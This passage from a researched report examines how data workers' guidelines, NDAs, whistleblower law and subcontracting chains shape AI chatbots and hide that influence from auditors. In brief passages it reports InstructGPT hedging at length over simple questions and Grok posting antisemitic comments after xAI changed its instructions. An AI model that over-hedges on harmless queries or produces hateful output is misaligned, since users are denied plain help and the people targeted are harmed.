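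OpenAI's instructions probably affected the model's manner too. The company told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. OpenAI also had contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Contractors could therefore favor an answer to a dangerous request in one stage and mark the same answer down in the other.

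Research on human annotators offers one rough measure of how much the instruction matters. In one public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, changing the question altered the annotators' priorities about as much as replacing the annotators with GPT-4o. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favoured. When principles conflict, an annotator's choice indicates which one the annotator put first, and many such choices yield a ranking of the principles. PKU-SafeRLHF records an overall preference for each pair of answers and separate judgements of which is more helpful and which is safer. Compared with the ranking from overall preferences, 26% of the pairs of principles changed order when annotators judged helpfulness, and 32% when they judged safety. Replacing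 the human preferences with GPT-4o's changed the order of 25%.

However, a new question is a cruder change than a new set of guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions on labels and on the finished model needed more study, and it still does. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) made a cleaner comparison using AI annotators. On every dataset, models given the original guidelines for human annotators produced substantially better labels than models given only a minimal task description. But the task was to mark entities in text, which has little to do with politics.

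Accounts of the workplace also suggest that workers have little say. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with managers and engineers, and concluded that the priorities and values of people above the annotators dictate their work. Most of these annotators labelled images for driverless cars, where there is usually a right answer, so someone who compares two replies about abortion may have more room to use their own judgment.

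There is evidence that annotators use such latitude. Buyl and colleagues later used GPT-4o to judge which answer each of 21 principles favoured in pairs from the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset. When all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, human annotators had chosen the other one 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was between 14% and 20%. These figures don't measure discretion alone, because GPT-4o can misjudge what a principle favours, and the annotators weren't working from these principles and may have had guidelines that asked for something else.

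Better guidelines could narrow annotators' latitude but probably not remove it. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues, principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify how to weigh one against the other in a borderline case, so the annotator, human or AI, still has to decide.

### What leaked guidelines asked for

Leaks have provided some of the best evidence of political and moral choices in guidelines. The most detailed example concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (February 2025) drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former workers. xAI told its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also gave them ten points to prioritise, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

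Almost any developer could have written those two points. The political content is in the worked examples. According to these, Grok should answer "a hard yes" when a user asks whether racism can affect white people. Replies that discussed racism's impact on marginalised groups or saw possible benefits in a Disney diversity quota were violations of the company's principles. In another example, where the question was whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm, the approved answer was that misgendering is hurtful but the scale of harm is very different. An auditor who read only the ten points would have missed most of this.

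Four workers felt the training methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One worker said xAI's training process for tutors seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning views, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". If the filtering did happen, xAI was changing its workforce and its guidelines in the same direction, and it would be very hard to separate their effects. The documents are good evidence of what xAI wanted tutors to prefer, but weaker evidence about Grok itself, because nobody has published a comparison of the model with and without that training.

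Apple's guidelines also reportedly changed in politically sensitive ways. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises a September 2025 investigation by Politico, which compared two sets of instructions for about 200 annotators at the contractor Transperfect in Barcelona. The March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and expanded a list of sensitive topics with subjects including diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan. Apple denied that it had shifted its approach or policy, but did not deny the specific edits. Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none of them changed any policy. If that count is right, the guidelines changed more than once a week on average, and the guidelines for a single model could exist in dozens of versions.

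The developer may not have written the workers' instructions. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used* describes a spreadsheet for workers at the vendor Surge AI who were fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The list allowed sources such as Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and banned others, including the *New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said the vendor had created the list without its involvement, and Surge AI declined to comment on that claim. If Anthropic is right, the vendor decided, without the developer's knowledge, which sources its workers could use.

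Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a leaked document was ever in use. After the magazine Inc. (2025) found Surge AI safety guidelines online, the company said the document was several years old and only for internal research. But Futurism reports that it was last updated in July 2024, about a year before the story. The document covered hate speech, violence and medical advice, among other topics, and outsiders cannot tell which models it affected, if any.

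### Written rules and feedback from AI models

Developers now get much of their feedback from AI models instead of people. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) traces this change to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which the developer writes a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. In a later stage, a model uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, as data workers do in RLHF. A newer method, deliberative alignment, extends AI-generated examples to models that reason step by step, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand.

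This would seem to make whoever wrote the principles the main source of values. Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that the developers often left it unclear who had chosen their aims. The developers all built these aims around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but rarely specified which should take priority when they conflict.

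The procedure can also leave conflicts between principles unresolved. Anthropic, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, says the model draws one principle from the list each time it judges an answer. It might therefore judge similar cases in opposite ways, depending on whether it draws a principle about privacy or one about free expression.

AI annotators also have their own tendencies. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the 21 principles in broadly similar ways, mostly with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. On the Anthropic dataset, their rankings differed from the human annotators' on 35% to 53% of the pairs of principles. These are old models and their successors may differ, but any AI annotator's tendencies come from its training, which may include data work done years earlier at another company. Data workers may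 therefore still influence a model's values when the feedback comes from an AI.

Human priorities may also be lost between the reward model and the finished chatbot. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the Anthropic data differed from the human ranking on only 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles. They then used reward models to train two language models, a Llama and a Mistral. These differed from the human ranking on 71% and 44% of the pairs, and were no closer to it than before the training. The researchers measured this by asking the models which answer they preferred, and these stated preferences may not match what the models write for users. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that auditing preference data alone would be enough to predict a chatbot's behaviour.

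A developer can sometimes change a model's behaviour without any data work. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's standing instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI ran experiments on the wording to find the lines responsible. In its account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, it blamed three passages, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human". Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role too. xAI could find the cause because it could alter the instructions and run the same model again, but outsiders can't rerun a model's training with a different workforce to test the workers' influence.

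### One flipped preference, two possible causes

The mix of workers can change which answer most judgements favour. Suppose workers compare two answers to a contested question. People in group A prefer answer 1 in 70% of comparisons, and people in group B prefer it in 40%. If group A makes 80% of the judgements, the overall share for answer 1 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If group A makes only 20%, the share is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

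A reward model converts these shares into scores with the formula given earlier for RLHF, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If p is the probability that a worker prefers answer 1, rearranging the formula gives

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.64, the gap is ln(0.64/0.36) = +0.58, so answer 1 gets the higher reward. With p = 0.46, the gap is ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, so answer 2 gets the higher reward. The ranking flips when group A's share of the judgements falls below a third.

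Changing the guidelines while keeping the original workforce can produce the same result. If the new guidelines tell workers to mark down a phrase that appears in answer 1, and each group's preference for that answer drops by 18 points, to 52% and 22%, the overall share is again 46% (0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 22%).

| Workforce | Guidelines | Share preferring answer 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | Old | 64% | +0.58 |
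| 20% A, 80% B | Old | 46% | −0.16 |
| 80% A, 20% B | New | 46% | −0.16 |

The last two rows give the reward model the same signal, so nobody could tell from the finished model whether the developer had changed the workers or their instructions.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify these gaps, by an amount that depends on β, the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of the model giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 would be the starting odds multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). With even starting odds and β = 0.1, the 64% majority becomes odds of about 315 to 1 in favour of answer 1. After the flip, the odds are about 5 to 1 against it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it can still make the chatbot almost always give the answer that a fairly narrow majority of workers preferred.

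An auditor could use the vendor's records to separate the two causes if they include a worker code and guideline version for every judgement. The auditor could then compare group A's judgements alone before and after the change. If group A still prefers answer 1 in 70% of comparisons, the mix of workers must have changed. If the figure has dropped to 52%, the guidelines are the more likely explanation, provided that the prompts and candidate answers stayed similar.

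### When to ask for identities and when for guidelines

An auditor should find out how much the workers disagreed while following the same guidelines before asking who they were. In the example, 60% of the judgements shifted from group A to group B, and the groups were 30 points apart, so the result changed by 18 points (60% of 30). If strict guidelines had narrowed the gap to 5 points, the same shift would have changed the result by only 3 points.

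Individual identities matter most when a few people supply much of the data, as in WebGPT, or when the developer claims that the workers had particular qualifications. Pseudonymous codes can't confirm those qualifications, and workers sometimes use false identities, so somebody has to check that the person behind a code really is a doctor or lawyer.

For a large workforce in which each person contributes little, aggregate figures on its composition are usually enough. These figures should break the judgements down by task and topic, because the effects of background can be narrow. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, training on women's toxicity ratings changed the models' toxicity but had no significant effect on their emotional awareness. A single table of the workforce's ages and nationalities would therefore be of limited use, even if accurate.

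The guidelines matter more when they prescribe answers to political or moral questions, when workers must match a reviewer's verdict to keep their jobs, and when people contribute mainly a rubric. An auditor would need their worked examples as well as their general principles. If an AI model gave the feedback, the auditor would also need to know which model and what principles and prompts it received. For something like Grok's posts in July 2025, an auditor should start with the chatbot's own instructions, and a list of xAI's tutors would probably explain very little.

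## What non-disclosure agreements cover and whom they silence

If a developer won't release its labelling guidelines, an outsider can still ask the people who worked from them, as Business Insider did with xAI's tutors. But a non-disclosure agreement can make it a breach of contract for workers to answer, and the company may then end the work, withhold pay or sue. How much this hides depends partly on the agreement's terms and partly on what workers believe those terms are.

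### The agreement, clause by clause

Companies rarely publish the non-disclosure agreements they use in outsourcing centres. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, used European data-protection law to obtain two from Sama, an outsourcing firm that does content moderation and data labelling. Both had belonged to content moderators. Five of the paper's seven authors come from the African Content Moderators Union, so their interpretation comes from one side of a labour dispute, but Sama itself supplied the documents.

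A US annotation platform makes a useful comparison, because HumanSignal's *Contractor Terms of Use* are public.

| Clause | Sama | HumanSignal |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Employee information, personal data and anything related to the company's operations | Material from the company and its customers, plus whatever the worker submits or produces |
| Exceptions | None that Tighanimine and colleagues describe | Government agencies; information about pay |
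| Duration | Until five years after the contract ends | No end date in the confidentiality section |
| Remedies | Court orders as well as money | Withheld payment, a closed account and any other legal remedy |
| Copies and return | Nothing that Tighanimine and colleagues describe | No copies without permission; the worker returns everything and deletes what is left |
| Worker's copy of the agreement | Not given at hiring | Online for anyone to read |

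Both definitions cover far more than what most people would call a business secret. Tighanimine and colleagues read clause 1 of the Sama agreement as barring workers from revealing their own hours, tasks and performance standards, which they would need to discuss to form a union. HumanSignal's definition covers less about employment but more about the work, including its scope and any "commentary, questions, feedback" that workers send in about their tasks. If a worker asks a reviewer why the guidelines favour one answer, that question is therefore confidential. On its help page *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*, HumanSignal lists guidelines among the things workers must not share and warns that some projects come with a further NDA.

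HumanSignal's exceptions let a worker give documents to any federal, state or local agency without telling the company. But there is no exception for journalists, academics, unions or private auditors, so an auditor who isn't a public official would need the company's permission before talking to workers about a project.

Under clause 6, a Sama worker whose contract ended in January 2022 can't speak freely until January 2027. By then the developer will probably have retired every model that the worker's labels helped train.

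Clause 7 entitles Sama to ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Someone who defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court, which is much more frightening than owing money. A judge would still have to grant Sama's request, but the two moderators' salary and allowance came to 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $460, and a lawyer could easily cost them more than that before any hearing. HumanSignal's terms send most of a worker's claims against the company to individual arbitration, which is usually private, so these disputes leave fewer court records for outsiders to read.

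Rules against keeping copies make audits harder. A worker with a saved copy of an answer could ask whether it went into training, but HumanSignal's terms require the worker to have deleted that copy. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's platforms, forbid workers to print project material, store it on their own devices or keep any records or logs of it. They also forbid workers to share task instructions with each other outside approved channels. A worker who follows these rules can describe the task instructions from memory but can't prove what they said.

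Some companies reserve the right to inspect their workers' records. Moonvalley, which makes AI video models, requires annotators in its *Annotator Master Services Agreement* to let it inspect their business records for up to a year after their last project, so that it can check whether they kept its secrets.

Workers may also not know what they agreed to. Sama gave the two moderators no copy of the NDA when it hired them. When one of them later demanded it, the first version lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11, which included the five-year term and the clause on court orders. The two agreements also gave slightly different company names, Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited, which leaves some doubt about who could sue.

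Mercor lets its contractors read each agreement in full before signing it and download the signed copy even after the contract ends, but it won't change clauses for anyone. Its rules on speaking are looser than Outlier's. Mercor tells contractors that they may discuss its platform, interviews, onboarding and management, and may describe their work in general terms, such as writing coding problems that models couldn't solve. They may not name clients, show examples or share screenshots.

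Confidentiality agreements can bind the companies that recruit data workers as well as the workers themselves. On its help page, Handshake, a careers network for students that also recruits data workers, tells universities that such agreements prevent it from naming the AI labs it works with. HumanSignal's confidentiality section is meant to benefit both HumanSignal and any third party that entrusted it with information, so a worker may owe secrecy to a developer whose name the worker never learned.

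### Why companies want secrecy

Outlier justifies its rules by citing its promises to clients, but that doesn't explain why the clients want secrecy. They have four main reasons, some of them strong.

The commercial reason for non-disclosure agreements is that guidelines and rubrics are expensive to develop and almost free to copy. A competitor that obtained a doctor's grading criteria would get most of the benefit without paying the doctor. Competitors can even learn from a vendor's name, because a developer that has just hired a firm specialising in nurses is probably working on medical advice.

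Data workers also handle other people's private information. Many of the prompts they judge came from real users, who may have described a diagnosis or a divorce, and moderators see images of victims. In these cases the NDA protects people outside the company, and anyone who cares about accountability should support that protection.

Test questions lose their value once they are public. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of them without having seen the answers. If 100 of the questions leak onto the web and the model memorises the answers during training, it will get those 100 right plus 60% of the other 400, for a total of 340, or 68%. Nobody could tell from the score that the extra eight points came from a leak. Safety tests have the same problem, so outside auditors have as much reason as developers to keep questions secret.

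The last reason for secrecy is to prevent manipulation. Vendors often catch careless or dishonest workers by mixing in items with known answers, and the check fails if workers share those answers. HumanSignal bans workers from sharing answers for roughly this reason. A leak can also help people attack the finished model. For example, a file of successful red-teaming prompts about weapons would be as useful to someone who wants to build a weapon as to the developer.

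These are good reasons to protect rubrics, users' prompts, test questions and records of attacks. They don't explain why a worker should keep quiet about unpaid hours, and they don't justify a ban on discussing everything related to a company's operations. A company might reply that a blanket rule is safer because workers can't reliably tell harmless details from harmful ones. That is true of some project details, but hardly of a worker's own pay.

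### Which audit facts are trade secrets

The law has its own way of separating valuable secrets from everything else. US federal law and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets use very similar tests. Information qualifies if

- people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by legitimate means;
- it has economic value because it is secret;
- the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

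All three conditions must hold. Signed NDAs are standard evidence of reasonable steps, so companies have a reason to make everyone sign one, including people who will never see anything sensitive. But an NDA can't make worthless information valuable, or make information secret if people already know it.

No court has examined the facts that an audit of data work would need, so what follows is a judgement of how the test would probably apply.

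| Fact | Trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased test questions | Very likely | Publication destroys their use |
| Preference data | Very likely | Costly to produce, and a competitor could train on it |
| Current guidelines and rubrics | Likely | A competitor could use them directly |
| Guidelines several years old | Uncertain | Developers have often replaced them, but they may still reveal a method |
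| Price the developer pays the vendor | Likely | Another vendor could undercut it |
| Name of the vendor | Often not | Many names have appeared in the press; an unannounced contract might qualify |
| Workforce's background, by group | Doubtful | Percentages are of little use to a competitor |
| Workers' own pay and hours | Rarely | Thousands of people know them, and job adverts state rates |

The hardest cases are guidelines with political content, such as xAI's worked examples for Grok. A competitor might learn something from them about xAI's methods. But publication probably harmed xAI mostly through embarrassment, and the US test is whether somebody else could profit from knowing or using the information. It is quite possible that only part of a document would qualify.

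A claim can also fail if the company did not take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Tighanimine and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider report that Scale AI had exposed sensitive data about clients, including Meta and xAI, in public Google Docs. If anyone with a link can read a company's guidelines, the company will find it harder to argue in court that it protected them.

This test gives workers limited protection. A fact that fails it can still be confidential under their contract, and the company can still sue them for disclosing it. The test matters more to lawmakers, because trade secrecy is the companies' strongest objection to disclosure rules (xAI has used it in a suit against a California law). It is a much weaker objection to private audits, since a secret shown to an auditor under a duty of confidence remains a secret.

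### Two-thirds of the workers approached said no

Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, tried to interview data labellers and content moderators in Kenya, Colombia, Ghana and the Philippines. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers approached in Colombia (71%) and 68 of the 110 in Kenya (62%) declined to speak, or about two-thirds across the two countries.

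With this many refusals, a researcher can be certain of very little. If half of the 42 Kenyans who spoke reported unpaid overtime, the true figure for all 110 could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the 68 who refused had worked it, to 81%, if all of them had. A researcher can't narrow that range without knowing why people refused, since the workers with the worst experiences may be the most afraid to talk or the most eager to.

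Organisers and union leaders told Equidem that workers refused interviews because of NDAs. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described workers arriving "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". They know the workforce well, but they also campaign against NDAs, and both Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee work with Equidem. Nobody measured the workers' own reasons for refusing. Some may have lacked time or not wanted to revisit traumatic material with a stranger. Others may have feared losing their jobs, as workers on short contracts would even without an NDA. There is also no figure for how often people in similar jobs without NDAs turn down interviews.

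Sama's five-year term suggests a way to find out. Researchers could approach people who left the company four years ago and people who left six years ago, and compare how many agree to talk. If the NDA is the main cause, the refusal rate should fall after the fifth year. (This would work only if workers know about the five years, and the two moderators had no copy of the clause.)

The fear of breaking an NDA is well documented. Onyango, a young Kenyan labeller who worked on subcontracted projects for Meta and OpenAI, told Equidem that the NDA ruled out sharing anything with family. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* worried that talking about the images in therapy would break the agreement. HumanSignal's terms forbid disclosure to "any person", with no exception for doctors or therapists, so a cautious reader of such a clause could reasonably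 conclude that it covers therapy, although it seems very unlikely that a company would sue over a therapy session.

NDAs don't silence every data worker. For Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they hadn't been properly trained. The training figure is more useful to an auditor because it bears on the quality of the data as well as on the job. The respondents chose to speak, so the survey can't show how many others stayed quiet, and the report itself asks companies to let workers organise without fear of breaching their NDAs. A survey can gather facts about pay and training without anyone handing over a document, but an outsider who wants to audit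 guidelines needs the text.

### What an NDA cannot lawfully forbid

Several laws override NDAs for particular people and kinds of information. Most protect reports to officials, and only a few protect talking to the public.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. That includes comparing wages and often talking to a union or a reporter. In *Stericycle* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if employees could reasonably read it as discouraging such activity. A clause like Sama's, which makes employee information confidential, would probably fail that test in an American employee's contract. The Board's standards tend to change with its membership, but the right itself is in the statute.

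Congress excluded independent contractors from the Act in 1947, and the large online platforms and expert networks rely mostly on contractors. The Board decides who counts as a contractor by looking at the actual relationship, including how much control the company has, rather than at the label. HumanSignal seems to have written its terms with a challenge to contractor status in mind. The terms state that the company won't control how people work, that the tasks fall outside its usual business and that each worker already has an independent trade. These are the three parts of the test California uses to decide who is a contractor under its labour code. HumanSignal lets its contractors discuss pay, though federal labour law would not require it to if they really are contractors.

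The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers contractors. A person can't be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer that leaves a notice of this immunity out of its agreement with a worker can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret case. The Act counts contractors as employees for this purpose, which is probably why HumanSignal's terms include the notice. The immunity covers trade-secret claims, but its wording does not mention claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't protect a worker who goes to a newspaper. The Speak Out Act of 2022 stops companies from using NDAs signed before a dispute to keep sexual harassment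 or assault quiet.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people. It covers employees, former workers, the self-employed and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, which would include most data workers in Europe. Someone who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach of the law isn't liable for breaking an NDA, and no contract can remove that protection. Reports normally go to the company or a public authority. The directive protects people who go public in narrower circumstances, such as when an authority has received a report and failed to act.

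The breach must fall within an area of EU law that the directive covers. These areas include data protection and product safety but not wages, and since August 2, 2026 they have also included the AI Act. A worker in Dublin who learned that a developer had given the European Commission misleading information about its training data could therefore report it under the directive. The AI Act doesn't regulate raters' pay or require guidelines to be politically neutral, so a report about either would need another legal basis. A moderator in Nairobi with a Kenyan employer would get little from the directive in practice, because it would be up to Kenyan courts to stop the employer from retaliating.

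California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at the companies that train the largest models. It forbids them to use contracts to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The danger must be specific and substantial and stem from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident. Covered employees may also report violations of the Act.

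But a covered employee under SB 53 is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include a person on the developer's payroll who tests whether a model will help to make a biological weapon. It would not include a contractor doing the same work through Mercor, or almost anyone who ranks ordinary answers. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a federal bill released in June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats opposed it within hours. If it passed, it might suspend SB 53, depending on whether SB 53 counted as regulating development.

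### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Ordinary whistleblower laws don't cover dangers that aren't yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2m in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risks that no law prohibited.

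The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly close the gap. It would protect reports of any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It would also protect reports that someone has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure is legal. The bill covers contractors and former contractors. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration clause like HumanSignal's couldn't keep a worker from seeking a remedy.

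The part about federal law may be the most useful to data workers. A vendor that broke federal wage law while its employees labelled training data would arguably have committed an AI violation. Guidelines that steer a chatbot towards one political party would be harder to count as a violation, because they usually break no federal law and create no specific danger to safety. Reports are protected if they go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to journalists, unions or researchers.

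The bill is also weak on subcontracting because it defines an employer as whoever pays the worker for work. A vendor that dropped a contractor for making a report would be liable, but a developer that had quietly asked the vendor to do so might not be, since it paid the vendor and not the worker.

Congress has made little progress on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* counts 22 groups behind the bill, but in June 2026 Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to a committee on the same day. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass protections that August.

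### Pay is easier to report than guidelines

Suppose several people each know that a project's vendor pays less than the law requires and that the project's guidelines tell workers to prefer answers that favour one political party. Under current law, their positions would be roughly as follows.

| Person | Illegal underpayment | Partisan guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's employee in the US | May discuss it with colleagues, a union and often the press | Little protection, unless the guidelines affect working conditions or break a law |
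| Independent contractor in the US | May report it to officials; may discuss it more widely if the contract allows | May report a suspected violation of law to officials |
| Data worker in the EU | Depends on national law | Protected only if the guidelines breach EU law on the directive's list |
| Sama employee in Kenya | Depends on Kenyan law | Depends on Kenyan law |
| Safety employee at a large developer in California | May discuss their own pay, and may report violations | SB 53 is unlikely to apply |

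The laws give workers more freedom to expose bad conditions than to reveal the instructions that shaped a model's values, because lawmakers wrote most of them with wages, fraud and safety in mind. As a result, an outsider who wants to know why a chatbot favors one side of a contested question can rarely count on a worker being free to explain.

A clear right to speak protects workers less when their work can stop without a dismissal. To win a retaliation case, a worker has to connect their complaint to something the company did afterwards. Sayidali and colleagues describe how hard this was to establish after OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had raised concerns about child safety. The company gave another reason for the dismissal, which the executive denied. A contractor may not even have been dismissed. Two-thirds of the American workers in the survey by Communications Workers of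 America already spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, so a few weeks without work after a complaint would not look unusual. Sama renewed one worker's contract for one year twice, then for one week, then for three months, and could have ended the job each time by letting the contract expire.

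## How subcontracting chains break the record

A data worker who is free to talk may still not know what an auditor needs to find out. A developer orders data from a vendor, which may pass the job to an outsourcing firm or ask a recruiter to find people. Each company tells the next only what it needs to do its share of the work. The data's provenance can be lost even if nobody hides or destroys a document, because the documents sit in several places and use different codes for the same piece of work.

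### What each link knows

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to answer chemistry questions better. It sends a vendor an order and guidelines. The vendor gives the project a codename, adds its own rules about sources and format, and hands the job to an outsourcing firm. The firm's worker sees the prompts, the combined rules and the codename, but not the developer's name or the purpose of the work. The firm replaces workers' names with codes before returning the work to the vendor. The vendor then merges several batches, perhaps assigning new codes, and sends the developer a file of answers and scores that doesn't show who did the work or what they were paid.

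The table shows the likely position in a chain like this one. Contracts vary, and some real chains are more open.

| Fact | Developer | Vendor | Outsourcing firm or recruiter | Worker | What the developer could demand by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Knows | Knows | Sometimes knows | Often has only a codename | Nothing needed |
| Model in training | Knows | Sometimes knows | Rarely knows | Rarely knows | Nothing needed |
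| Who wrote the guidelines | Knows its own part | Knows its own additions and what the developer sent | Knows its own additions | Sees the text, seldom the authors | Every dated version, with its author |
| Workers' identities | Has codes or totals | Has names if it hires directly, otherwise codes | Has names, as the workers gave them | Knows their own | A coded list and the right to check a sample |
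| Workers' pay | Knows the price it pays the vendor | Knows what it receives and pays out | Knows the wages | Knows their own, including unpaid hours | Payroll and time records |
| Final use of the data | Knows | Can guess from the order | Rarely knows | Rarely knows | Nothing needed |

Three facts are missing from every column. No party knows who wrote all of the guidelines if each company has added to them. No party knows the whole workforce's real hourly wage, because the firm keeps the payroll and only the workers know how long they worked unpaid. And no party can connect a named person to the final use of that person's judgements, because the firm knows who the person is while the developer knows the use.

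To connect the records, an auditor would need a lookup table from each company that changed the codes. If three companies changed them, and each independently has a 90% chance of still having its table, the chance that all three tables still exist is about 73% (0.9³).

A developer could prevent most of this through its contract with the vendor, though no contract can recover information that was never recorded. The contract could require the vendor to keep dated guidelines, lookup tables and payroll records for a fixed number of years, to admit inspectors, and to impose the same duties on any company further down the chain. The developer wouldn't need to hold anyone's name itself. It would often have the bargaining power to demand these terms, since a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a data-work company's revenue, according to Silva.

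### Mercor's workers and "the client"

For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature that The Verge published with *New York Magazine*, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers. One, a former freelance journalist whom he calls Katya, had clicked on a LinkedIn advert in which a company called Crossing Hurdles promised copywriting work at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her on camera. She then joined hundreds of people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rurics for other workers to review. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. They paused the project after two days and cancelled it a few days later.

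Dzieza describes this as standard practice. Projects have codenames, and workers who discover the customer's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking the rules that they disguise the codename in public forums, where a project called "Raven" becomes "Poe". A researcher who found complaints about "Poe" would have to identify the project and then the customer to know which developer to ask.

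Mercor's workers sometimes know the client. About 5,000 were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited them to join a new one, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16. In Mercor's records, these would look like two separate projects. Mercor also removed the workers from the old Slack workspace, and the new one had no support or help channels. OpenAI's researchers settled edge cases for InstructGPT's contractors in a chat room, so channels like these can hold part of the real guidelines. The workers could no longer read the old messages, though Mercor may have kept them.

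The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Dzieza's account doesn't establish whether Meta had started paying Mercor less or Mercor was keeping a larger share. An auditor would need Mercor's contract with Meta as well as the payslips to find out.

Vendors can lack information too. A senior employee of a major data company told Dzieza that the AI labs "want to keep us in the dark", and that the vendor therefore keeps its workers in the dark. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it is plausible because developers often don't know in advance what data they will need.

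Even the records a vendor keeps can be wrong. Mercor tracks working time with a program called Insightful. One worker, Chris, switched it off while reading instructions and kept working for free when he ran over the target time. A retail specialist whose target had fallen from eight hours per task to three and a half switched it off to get help from ChatGPT and Copilot, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Both logs would understate the time worked, and the second would also attribute a chatbot's work to a human expert. If Mercor pays according to the log, an auditor who compared it with the payroll would find no discrepancy. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described tighter time limits as projects went on, which gives workers a reason to switch off the tracker.

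### Google's raters and GlobalLogic

Google's raters usually know whose model they are working on. Varsha Bansal's *Guardian* investigation, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), drew on interviews with 10 current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. Google uses GlobalLogic and other firms to have people rate the output of its Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results.

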